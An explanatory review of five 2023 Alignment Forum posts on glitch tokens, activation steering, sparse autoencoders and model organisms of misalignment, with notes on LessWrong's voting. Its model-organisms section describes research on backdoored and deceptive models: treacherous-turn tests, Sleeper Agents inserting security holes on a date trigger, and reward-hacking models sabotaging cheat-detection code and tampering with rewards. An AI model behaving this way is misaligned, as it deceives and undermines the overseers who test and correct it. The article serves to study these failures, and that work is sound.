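# SolidGoldMagikarp, activation steering, sparse autoencoders and model organisms on the Alignment Forum in 2023

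## The 2023 Review, and how a language model handles text

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts how a text will continue. Its developers use an automatic procedure to adjust millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good, rather than writing rules by hand. Afterwards, nobody can tell what the numbers do just by reading them. In 2023 several groups published work on this problem on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making powerful AI systems act in line with human values.

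Five posts from 2023 took different approaches to studying language models. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* reported strings of text that made well-known models behave strangely. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed building models with deliberate faults in order to study them. *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* changed a model's output by altering its internal numbers while it ran. *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, split those internal numbers into parts that a person can name. More than a year later, readers of the forum LessWrong voted on four of the five posts.

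### The forum and its yearly review

The Alignment Forum opened in 2018. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts by 2021, though only 50 to 100 members could post without staff review. The site was built and is run by the team behind LessWrong, a larger forum with a broader scope, and the two share a database. Everything posted on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Posts go up immediately, without peer review. Readers then judge them by commenting and by giving or withholding points, which both sites call karma.

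*The LessWrong 2018 Review*, which announced the site's first annual review, observed that comments and votes push authors towards controversy, while a rigorous post may draw few comments because it leaves less to criticise. New posts also feel exciting, which can raise their karma. A year later, readers can ask whether the idea has become a tool that people use. LessWrong therefore reviews the previous calendar year's posts each December. *SolidGoldMagikarp*, posted on 5 February 2023, had been public for 22 months when its review began.

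Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, opened the 2023 Review on 4 December 2024 with the post *The 2023 LessWrong Review*. Anyone who had created an account before 1 January 2023 could vote. In the first phase, planned for two weeks, voters cast preliminary votes on posts from 2023, and a post needed two positive votes to advance. During the next four weeks, anyone could write a review commenting on what a post had added, whether its claims were accurate, or what had come of it. Posts with at least one review went on to a two-week final vote.

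### What a vote costs

The final vote was quadratic. Each voter had 500 points, and the first unit of strength behind a post used 1 point, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, so a vote of strength *n* used *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. Raemon suggested a strength of 1 for a good post (1 point), 4 for one that was "quite important" (10 points) and 9 for a crucial piece of intellectual progress (45 points).

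A voter who thinks *Steering GPT-2-XL* was crucial might give it a 9, which takes 45 points. The same points could have given four posts a 4 each and five more a 1 each, for a total strength of 21, so a voter who gives a 9 presumably does think the post was crucial. Negative votes take as many points as positive ones, and people do use them. In the first Review, one voter used 465 of 500 points on a vote of −30 against a single post.

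*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) gave the theoretical case for the scheme. If the price of the next vote rises in proportion to the number already bought, people keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, and the number they buy reveals how much they care. This works only if the value people place on a vote is proportional to the value they place on changing the result. Commenters on *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, where the LessWrong team first proposed the method, noted that this could fail because a voter who is sure that a favourite post will get in anyway has reason to spend the points elsewhere, which makes the post look less valued than it is. One commenter with a background in voting theory was sceptical of quadratic voting in general, because organised factions can exploit it, but conceded that LessWrong, with its engaged electorate and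 few factions, was close to the ideal place to try it.

LessWrong then multiplied each vote by the voter's "strong vote power", a sliding scale already used in everyday voting on the site. In earlier years, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma had counted three times as much as other votes. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, active users reach a multiplier of about 6 fairly quickly, most long-standing ones have 8 or 9, and a few have 14. A vote of 9 from someone with a multiplier of 8 adds 72 to a post's total. To keep ballots anonymous, the team published the strength of each vote before multiplication, so outsiders cannot recompute the ranking from the published votes.

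### The figures and the ranks

People wrote 6,264 posts on LessWrong in 2023. Voters nominated 662 of them, 209 ended with at least one review and a positive vote total, and the site featured 50 on its "Best of LessWrong" page. Exactly 100 people wrote reviews and 408 voted.

The 662 probably include posts with a single preliminary vote, since a commenter who looked during the discussion phase found only 392 posts listed as nominated. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* shows a similar gap, with 579 posts in the nomination phase and 363 that got the two votes needed to advance. The published ranking for 2023 has 214 entries, five more than 209. LessWrong does not explain the difference, though five posts with a total of zero or less would account for it.

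The published list starts at 0. Counting from 1, the places are these:

| Post | Rank | Among the 50 honoured |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Organisms of Misalignment* | 16th | yes |
| *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* | 18th | yes |
| *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* | 19th | yes |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | 74th | no |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions* | not on the list | no |

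It is unknown whether anyone nominated the Cunningham post, because the results name only the posts that reached the end. LessWrong's collection of 2023 reviews contains none that is recognisably about it. Under the rules, it must have lacked either a second positive vote or a written review, neither of which would be a judgment of its quality. *The Waluigi Effect*, one of the most popular posts of the year with 643 karma points and 188 comments, had no review in LessWrong's listing and is also missing from the ranking. The research in the Cunningham post passed ordinary peer review, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) presented it at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

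After the first vote, which had 59 participants, the organisers estimated in *2018 Review* that the ranking could be trusted to within roughly ten places. The median post had received 17 votes, and two or three people with moderately strong opinions could move it about that far. The 2023 vote had seven times as many participants, and no comparable estimate exists for it, but it would still be unwise to read anything into the order of the posts at 16th, 18th and 19th. The drop to 74th is too large to dismiss in the same way. It is especially odd because *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which attacks the usefulness of the whole line of research to which *Towards Monosemanticity* belongs, placed 26th.

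The vote does seem to capture something that first reactions miss. A commenter on the 2018 results found a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its score in the Review, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Voters rate how useful a post seems in hindsight, on a scale from "good" to "crucial", not whether its results are correct. The team had considered a separate question about correctness. When one of them scored the 2018 posts for both importance and soundness of reasoning, the two scores were nearly always the same, which suggests that voters would have struggled to separate them.

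The proposal for the 2018 vote conceded that many users cannot tell which alignment posts are good, and its author admitted to relying partly on the opinions of trusted researchers. If other voters do the same, 408 ballots contain far fewer than 408 independent judgements. One reviewer in the 2023 round complained that a highly rated post had reached a true conclusion by an invalid argument and had won its votes because its author was famous. A high rank is therefore decent evidence that people kept using an idea, but finding out whether an experiment holds up requires running it again.

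### From text to tokens

Understanding the experiments requires some knowledge of how a language model handles text. The example here is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, given the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the".

A language model receives text as numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For example, it cuts "The cat sat on the" into five tokens: "The", " cat", " sat", " on" and " the". Each token has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token includes any space before it, and capital and lowercase letters produce different tokens, so "The" is number 464 and " the" is number 262. Nothing in the numbering indicates that these are the same word. The tokenizer usually splits a rare word into several tokens.

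Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (single characters, for English text), finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. For example, "t" and "h" may become "th", and later "th" and "e" may become "the". OpenAI repeated this step 50,000 times. The resulting tokens, the 256 starting bytes and a special end-of-text marker make up GPT-2's fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

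The model's training begins only after the tokenizer is built, and it may use different text. A string may be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but hardly occur in the training text, perhaps because the developers filtered out the pages it came from. The token stays in the vocabulary, but the model is barely trained on it. *SolidGoldMagikarp* discusses strings of this kind.

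### From tokens to a prediction

The model uses each token's number to look up a row in a large table. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, each embedding has 1,600 entries. The embeddings start out random, and training gradually adjusts them so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, but the model can learn how a token is used only from texts that contain it. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position, which helps it distinguish "the cat sat on the dog" from "the dog sat on the cat", since both contain the same words.

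The example sentence has now become five vectors, one per token. They pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. A layer does not replace the vector at a position: it reads the vector, computes a change and adds the change on. If **x**ₖ is the vector on arrival at layer *k* and **d**ₖ is what the layer computes, the next layer receives

**x**ₖ₊₁ = **x**ₖ + **d**ₖ

For example, if the vector had two entries instead of 1,600, adding the change (0.5, 0.1) to (0.2, −1.0) would give (0.7, −0.9). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds its output to it. The steering experiments depend on this, because it lets an experimenter add their own vector at any point and have the later layers process it like any other contribution.

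Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, copies information from earlier positions to later ones. At the last position of the example, the stream begins with little more than the embedding of " the", which could precede almost any noun. Attention can add the information that a cat sat on something. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Its individual units are the model's neurons.

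Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes a particular text, such as the contents of the residual stream and the outputs of the neurons. The model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one text to the next. "The cat sat on the" and "The cat slept under the" produce different activations with the same weights.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at the last position with every token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

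*p*ᵢ = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. Imagine a vocabulary of only three tokens, with made-up scores of 4 for " mat", 3 for " floor" and 1 for " moon". The three powers are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, and the probabilities come to 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. During training the procedure compares such predictions with the token that really came next and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have scored higher.

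To produce text, a program picks one token, either by drawing at random according to these probabilities or by always taking the most probable one. Always taking the most probable token is called temperature zero, and it should always give the same output for the same input. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. If it picked " mat", the model now receives "The cat sat on the mat", and a full stop is a likely next token.

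## Faults found by chance and faults built on purpose

### Odd tokens near the centre

In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), who both worked at the alignment research training programme SERI-MATS, were trying to compute which prompt makes a language model most likely to continue with a chosen word. They borrowed their method from image recognition. To see what an image classifier has learned about goldfish, a researcher can feed it random pixels and adjust them step by step until the score for "goldfish" is as high as possible. Tokens are harder to adjust step by step, because no token lies a tenth of the way from " cat" to " dog". But each token's embedding is a list of numbers, so Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted embeddings instead and kept pulling them back towards those of real tokens.

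The resulting prompts need not be sensible English. A reader who tried the method on a paragraph about COVID had to change only a few tokens to make " 74" the next token with a probability above 99.5 per cent. The reader also noted that such attacks dated back to at least 2019.

The method depends on similar tokens having similar embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had examined this with k-means clustering, which places centre points among the embeddings, assigns each token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, then repeats the last two steps. Many of the groups made sense. To see what each group was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre, and the same few strings kept appearing: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings usually did not belong to the group whose centre they were nearest to.

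These tokens lie close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, an openly available model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, the mean distance from that average is 1.003, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 away.

Geometry shows why such a token would keep turning up. Suppose a group has 100 tokens, all at distance 1 from the overall centre and in directions at right angles to one another. The group's average is then 1/√100 = 0.1 from the overall centre but √(1 − 1/100) ≈ 0.995 from each member, so a token at the overall centre is about ten times closer to the average than any member is. Tokens in a real group point in partly similar directions, which weakens the effect, but the central token is still nearest as long as the group's average is less than about 0.71 from the overall centre.

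### What the tokens did to the models

Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT to repeat them. It answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan".

They moved on to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, because they could set its temperature to zero. Its replies were stranger. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk." For " petertodd", it once spelled out, letter by letter, a sentence about nothing being fair in this world of madness. For " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

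At temperature zero, a model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that answers varied with the odd tokens because these leave several continuations with almost equal scores, so rounding errors determine which one ranks first. This is plausible, since OpenAI's service also showed small variations on ordinary prompts, where one continuation usually scores far enough above the rest that the variations don't change the answer.

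They then asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and used pattern matching to discard every token that came back intact. A few thousand remained. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to copy each list, which left 374 tokens. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly fragments that rarely stand alone. For example, ChatGPT repeats "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics".

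The figure of 133 is rough. Rumbelow and Watkins later extended the list to 141, and they used their judgement to separate "weird" from "confused". The search also kept only tokens that disrupted two models, so its second step would have excluded any that disrupted only davinci-instruct-beta.

In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) added a cleaner test on three models with public embeddings. They showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then gave it a new string to copy. For comparison, they used 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings.

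| Model | Odd tokens copied (of 85) | Words copied (of 100) | Nonsense copied (of 100) | Where odd tokens cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 | near the centre |
| GPT-2-XL | 43 | 98 | 94 | far from the centre |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 | near the centre |

The most important result here is that GPT-J copied every nonsense string, so it can repeat an unfamiliar string when the tokenizer splits it into familiar pieces. The failures come from unfamiliar strings that have their own token.

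### Where the tokens came from

Members of r/counting, a section of Reddit, count upwards together, one number per comment, and the most active have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. A commenter found " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several other odd tokens in an online list of names that seems to be the section's leaderboard. Other odd tokens come from online shops, log files and computer games. The text used to build the tokenizer evidently included such pages, but the training text probably contained few of them. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, 99 of GPT-2's tokens never occur.

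If a token never appears in the training data, nothing adjusts its input embedding, which stays near its random starting value. Every training example still adjusts the token's output score *z*ᵢ, in proportion to *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave it. Because the token never comes next, *y*ᵢ is always 0 and every example pushes the score down. The model ends up with a meaningless input vector for the token and a strong tendency not to produce it, which fits both the strange replies and the failure to repeat the token.

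One commenter who gave much the same explanation argued that the clustering was an artefact of GPT-2, which uses the same table to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so the downward push at the output also moves the input embeddings. The commenter believed that GPT-3 had separate tables and would not show the pattern. Another reader replied that GPT-J also has separate tables, and the list of central tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins published was GPT-J's. A shared table therefore cannot be the cause of the cluster, though it may well make the pattern less clear. In GPT-2 small, which has a shared table, " externalToEVA" is the token closest to the centre, while "inventoryQuantity", also on the list of odd tokens, is among the farthest from it.

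Others attribute the whole phenomenon to "hubness", a known effect in spaces with many dimensions, where a few points become near neighbours of many others. This explains well how Rumbelow and Watkins came across the tokens, and the example of the 100 tokens above is a simple case of it. It does not explain why these particular tokens are near the centre, or why the model produced insults. In GPT-2-XL the odd tokens tend to lie as far from the centre as possible, and the model still failed to copy 42 of the 85.

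According to a later argument, most glitch tokens are rare in the training data because of how byte-pair encoding works, not because developers filtered them out. Byte-pair encoding builds longer tokens from shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. For example, " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090. The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full username appears, so the name can occur thousands of times in the training text without producing token 42,089. The fragment " practition" is a clearer example because nobody would remove pages about practitioners from a training set. It is still rare because " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens. A search of OpenWebText found " practition" only 13 times, mostly in misspellings.

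This explanation works well for fragments, and Rumbelow and Watkins list 14 families of odd tokens in which one string contains another. It explains less about " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is the longest string in its family and so can't be absorbed into a larger token. Both causes probably contribute, and both leave the model with a token it has hardly ever processed.

### After the discovery

OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, nine days after the post, but davinci-instruct-beta kept giving strange replies. Such tokens no longer have to be found by chance. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes an automatic method that looks for tokens whose embeddings show signs of too little training, then confirms them by asking the model to repeat them. The method found under-trained tokens in many models, not only OpenAI's.

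*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) received 675 karma and 208 comments, but only one written review. The reviewer accepted that the mechanism is now understood and that newer models have mostly or entirely lost the fault, but thought the post still showed how alien a language model can be when its input is unlike anything in its training. A person who meets an unknown written symbol does not reply "You are a banana", however easy it is to think of a chatbot as a sort of person in ordinary conversation. The reviewer conceded that the comparison may be unfair, since a person can break a symbol down into lines and dots, while a token reaches the model as a single unit.

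The review also linked the episode to mesa-optimisers, trained models that pursue goals of their own, possibly different from the goal of the training. Some people dismiss these as science fiction, and the reviewer replied that glitch tokens would have sounded like science fiction too. That is a fair argument against dismissing an idea for sounding odd, but it gives no reason to expect mesa-optimisers, because a vector that training never adjusted involves no goal. Readers' interest in the tokens as characters also faded. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* lists a later post about " petertodd" alone in 161st place.

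### The case for building faults

Glitch tokens were easy to confirm because anyone could type one in and see how the model responded. Some of the failures that most worry alignment researchers would be much harder to catch, since a model that is good at deceiving its developers will also pass their tests. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, posted in August 2023 with an invitation to join their team at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer, Carson Denison and Ethan Perez proposed creating such failures deliberately, so that researchers know they are there and can study what causes and removes them. Biologists do something similar when they breed fruit flies and mice to have a disease they want to study.

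"Model Organisms of Misalignment" describes two failures. In deceptive inner misalignment, a model performs well in training so that its developers will deploy it, then pursues a different goal. In sycophantic reward hacking, a model behaves well where people check its work carefully but gets its reward illegitimately where they check less, for example by taking control of the system that hands out the rewards. In 2023 there was almost no strong evidence of either. The post's explanation is that each failure needs several ingredients at once: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to deceive, and enough knowledge of the model's own situation to tell training from real use. The plan was to demonstrate each ingredient separately and then combine them.

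One of the proposed experiments tests for a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it is free to misbehave. The experimenter gives a model a private scratchpad for reasoning and a hidden instruction, for example to tell users that the AI hates them, and labels every conversation as either training or deployment. The experimenter then trains the model with human feedback, which rewards answers that look helpful, harmless and honest, and removes the scratchpad's contents before each answer is scored. If the model carries out the hidden instruction when the label later changes to "deployment", the training has taught it to behave only while the label says "training". The model's goal has to extend beyond a single conversation, because otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting.

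Another experiment tests whether a model trained on the preferences of a human judge who likes short answers and knows no Spanish will produce a Spanish translation that is short and wrong. In a third experiment, a model that writes code can rewrite the function that calculates its reward.

Hubinger and colleagues accepted the objection that a model told to turn on its users, and told when to do it, is just following instructions. They called such help "spoonfeeding" and set out four levels of realism. At the lowest level, explicit prompting or training produces the behaviour, which proves only that the model is capable of it. At the second, the behaviour appears in a setting chosen to encourage it. At the third, it arises in normal training, and at the fourth, it arises even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. Researchers would begin with as much spoonfeeding as necessary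 and reduce it step by step. In the treacherous-turn test, they could train the hidden instruction into the model's weights and drop the prompt, or remove the labels so that the model has to infer whether it is in training. The amount of help the model still needs is a rough measure of how far away the natural failure is.

### What researchers built

According to the proposal, treacherous turns would be unlikely in practice if ordinary training with human feedback removed the deceptive behaviour from every model built to show it. The post also hinted at early evidence to the contrary. Hubinger and colleagues published that evidence in January 2024 in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest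 models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to detect.

This is still a result from the lowest level, because the experimenters put the fault in deliberately. It shows that safety training can leave a hidden fault in place, but not how likely such a fault is to arise.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic went much further in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by trial and error on real tasks from the company's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage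 the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Safety training with human feedback made it behave in ordinary conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained on longer tasks with tools. When the team instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The documents about cheating were still a form of spoonfeeding, so this belongs at the second level or a little above it. But the sabotage was a by-product, which makes it much closer to what the 2023 post proposed than a fault triggered by a date.

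### Objections to the method

A fault built on purpose may work differently from a natural one. If a model misbehaves because a prompt told it to, a fix that works on it may fail on a model that picked up a bad goal during training. The post called this "a real risk" and recommended producing the same failure in many different ways, reasoning that a finding that holds across all of them is more likely to hold in a new case. This is sensible, but it only reduces the problem, because researchers still have to think of each way to produce the failure.

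Commenters also disagreed about what the experiments measure. Suppose developers train a model only on very easy maths problems. Its answers would fit a policy of answering as well as possible, but they would fit equally well a policy of answering like a 12-year-old, who would make mistakes on harder problems. One commenter suggested measuring how hard an experimenter must push to get the second policy, as a clue to how readily training would produce it unprompted. Another replied that this shows what a model can do and what the training data allow, but very little about what the model is inclined to do. The second commenter seems right about any single experiment, but a series in which the push gets steadily weaker is more informative. The four levels are meant to provide such a series.

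The more obvious worry is that making harmful models on purpose is dangerous. The post argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious damage, since they still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without help. It added that the researchers would only adjust existing models and that nobody would release the resulting models. The first reassurance applies only while models remain weak. The post argued for starting early because the risk is smallest with the weakest models, which implies that repeating an experiment on a stronger model requires stricter precautions.

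The claim that the work is useful whatever happens is a weaker part of the case. If model organisms prove easy to make, they serve as a warning, and if they prove hard to make, that is evidence that alignment is easier than people feared. The second inference holds only if the difficulty comes from the models themselves, and not from the experimenters' methods or from a model capable enough to avoid showing the fault. The post argued that this last possibility was unlikely to come first, because models that deceive badly should appear before models that deceive well.

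The post's only reviewer in the 2023 Review wrote that this class of experiment had "proved very fruitful", but thought the post did not describe the range of possible experiments especially well. The reviewer also admitted to having partly misunderstood the term "model organisms" at first. The reviewer valued the post for explaining the plan behind later papers, naming *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study of models that tamper with their own rewards.

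Glitch tokens are clearly realistic faults, because they turned up in products that people were already using. Their frequency is also known: the 133 tokens make up about 0.26 per cent of the vocabulary. Their cause was much harder to establish, because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings and readers had to piece the explanation together from GPT-2, GPT-J and an imitation of the training text. In *Sleeper Agents*, the experimenters created the fault deliberately, so they knew its cause exactly and could check whether a given treatment removed it. However, building more such models would not show how often the fault occurs in models that companies train in the ordinary way.

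## Steering GPT-2-XL by adding vectors to its activations

In *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, posted on 13 May 2023, Alex Turner, Monte MacDiarmid and three colleagues reported that adding a suitable vector to the activations of OpenAI's GPT-2-XL while it ran could make the model write more lovingly, more angrily or about weddings. They called the technique activation addition and the added vector a steering vector. Unlike researchers who build model organisms, they did not train the model further.

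### How activation addition works

The experimenter picks two short prompts that differ in one property, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter runs the model on each prompt and, just before a chosen layer, records the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Subtracting one recording from the other gives the steering vector. The experimenter multiplies this vector by a coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. The remaining layers then run as usual.

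Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the paper that grew out of the post, set this out as an algorithm. If **x**ₖ is the residual stream of the new prompt on arrival at layer *k*, the layer receives

**x**ₖ + *c*(**x**ₖ⁺ − **x**ₖ⁻)

where **x**ₖ⁺ and **x**ₖ⁻ are the recordings from the two contrasting prompts and *c* is the coefficient. The addition happens separately at each token position, usually starting from the front of the prompt. A short steering vector changes only the first few positions directly, and attention carries its effect to the later ones.

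The post explains this with a simplified model in which the residual stream at each position is a single number instead of 1,600. The new prompt is "I love dogs", preceded by a marker that the software puts at the start of every text. Just before layer 6, the numbers at "I", " love" and " dogs" are 20, 35 and 5. The prompt " wedding" gives −10 at the marker and 36 at " wedding". Adding these with a coefficient of 1 lowers the number at the marker by 10 and raises the one at "I" from 20 to 56. The numbers at " love" and " dogs" don't change. A coefficient of 2 would raise the number at "I" to 92.

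This example uses only one prompt to make the vector. A reader asked why the vector changes the marker at all, since the marker comes before " wedding" and can't contain any information about it. When the vector is made by subtracting one of two contrasting prompts from the other, it is zero at the marker, because attention only copies information forwards and the marker therefore has the same activations in every prompt.

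The team added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector at layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with "you're a coward" and the steered model with "you're a wonderful person".

According to the post, subtracting "Hate" matters because adding "Love" alone with a coefficient of 10 produced rather unloving text. The evidence for this is thin. One commenter compared "Love" alone with "Love" minus "Hate" at a coefficient of 5, without knowing which was which, and judged "Love" alone more loving in 15 trials and the pair more loving in 12. Turner replied that the preference for pairs came from early tests with other prompts, and had no experiment to cite.

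The added vectors are also surprisingly large. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector has about the same norm as the activations it is added to, and the team multiplied it by 10. The steering vector then makes up roughly ten elevenths of the next layer's input at those positions, yet the model still wrote coherent, if abusive, sentences.

### Testing the wedding vector

The team generated three continuations for most of its examples and printed the best one. It chose the post's opening example from 30 continuations because it wanted a striking change of mood without swearing. Examples chosen this way show that steering can work, but not how reliably, and they could hide damage to the model's other abilities.

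The team therefore also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A wedding vector that works should lower perplexity on text about weddings. If it also raises perplexity on other text, it is damaging the model.

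GPT-4 wrote two test essays, one on trends in the wedding industry and one on trends in shipping. The team split both into sentences and measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without a " weddings" vector. They made the vector by subtracting the activations for a space from those for " weddings", and added it before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1. For comparison, they also ran the unmodified model with " weddings" typed in front of each sentence. The table gives perplexity after each change divided by perplexity before it, so a figure below 1 means better prediction.

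| Change | Wedding text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the " weddings" vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Typing " weddings" before the sentence | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Both changes helped on wedding text by about the same amount, but the typed word made the model 13 per cent worse on shipping text, while the vector did no harm there. The vector therefore does something different from inserting a word. As the post acknowledged, the result does not show that steering beats prompting, because someone who wanted text about weddings would write an instruction rather than type one stray word.

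The result also depends on the layer and the coefficient. Vectors added before layer 9 raised perplexity on the shipping essay, and at layer 16 coefficients above 3 began to do damage. Several of the post's examples used coefficients of 4 to 15, and the team conceded that some of these probably made the model worse.

Turner and colleagues later repeated the wedding test on 300,000 web documents, half of them containing words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and again found that steering improved prediction on wedding text and changed little elsewhere. They also found that, when generating text freely, the model wrote about weddings more than 90 per cent of the time with steering at the best layer, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

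### Random vectors and bare embeddings

To test whether any large disturbance would change the output, the team made random vectors of the same length as "Anger" minus "Calm" and added them at the same place. At a coefficient of 1, they had no visible effect. At 10, the text changed somewhat (the model began calling Shrek "she") but stayed about as coherent as before. Over dozens of prompts, the random vectors shifted the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The text must therefore become angry because of the anger vector's direction, not its size.

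The team also tested whether the method works only by inserting the word "Anger" into the prompt. If it does, the token's embedding should be enough, without everything that layers 0 to 19 add to it in the activations recorded before layer 20. The team subtracted the embedding of "Calm" from that of "Anger", multiplied the difference by 10 and added the result before layer 20, but the text was no angrier than usual.

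Embeddings are much shorter than activations at layer 20, so this vector might have been too weak. The team therefore recorded a vector before layer 2, scaled it up by a factor of 2.9 to match the length of the layer-20 vector, and added it before layer 20. This made the text angrier, but less so than the ordinary steering vector did. Layers 2 to 19 evidently contribute something that lengthening the early vector can't replace.

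Steering helps researchers understand models as well as control them. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from the activations whether a text is about love, but the model may never use the information the probe finds. If adding a vector makes the model's text more loving, then later layers do respond to that direction. The vector may combine several things, so this does not prove that GPT-2-XL has a single direction for love or weddings, and the post warned against assuming that it does.

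### What the vectors failed to do

The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French. "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English nonsense in which "the 'appelle' is a mare". A reader then had more success with GPT-2 small, using 56 additions built from sentences that begin in English and switch to French. The output looked like French but meant nothing. The unmodified model could not write proper French either, even after a French prompt, so a better vector would not have helped much. When Turner tried the reader's additions on GPT-2-XL, they worked at 0.8 of their original strength but not at 0.5. At 0.8, they probably overwrote most of the prompt's information at the positions where they were added.

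Conditional instructions failed too. The team tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with "aaaahhhh", but it produced a passage about geese that turned into wailing. A steering vector could make the model mention something, but couldn't limit the mention to cases where a condition held.

Other failures are harder to explain. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked well, but " anger" minus "calm" had little effect, even though the prompts differ only in a space and capital letters and the two vectors are similar in length. A vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" worked at a coefficient of 4 and ruined the text at 100, yet the anger vector gave readable text at 2,000. One commenter suggested that the two wedding sentences are too alike, because a person who announces that they don't constantly talk about weddings probably talks about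 them a lot. The difference between them might then be something the model never normally encounters. Nobody tested this, but it is a reason to doubt that a pair of opposite sentences always isolates the intended property.

### A new method or an old one

One reader called the post "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen" and estimated that it had lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. Twelve days after the post appeared, the reader ranked training with human feedback above steering for what it gets models to do, but still thought steering opened up more promising directions.

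Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, asked for a fuller comparison with earlier work, above all with *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a paper from December 2022. In task arithmetic, researchers finetune a model (train it further on a particular task) and subtract the old weights from the new ones. They can add the difference to a model's weights to strengthen an ability, or subtract it to weaken one. The post had covered this paper in one sentence of a footnote. Hendrycks had at first missed much of the post's related-work section because of a confusing page break, and part of the argument that followed was about that mistake.

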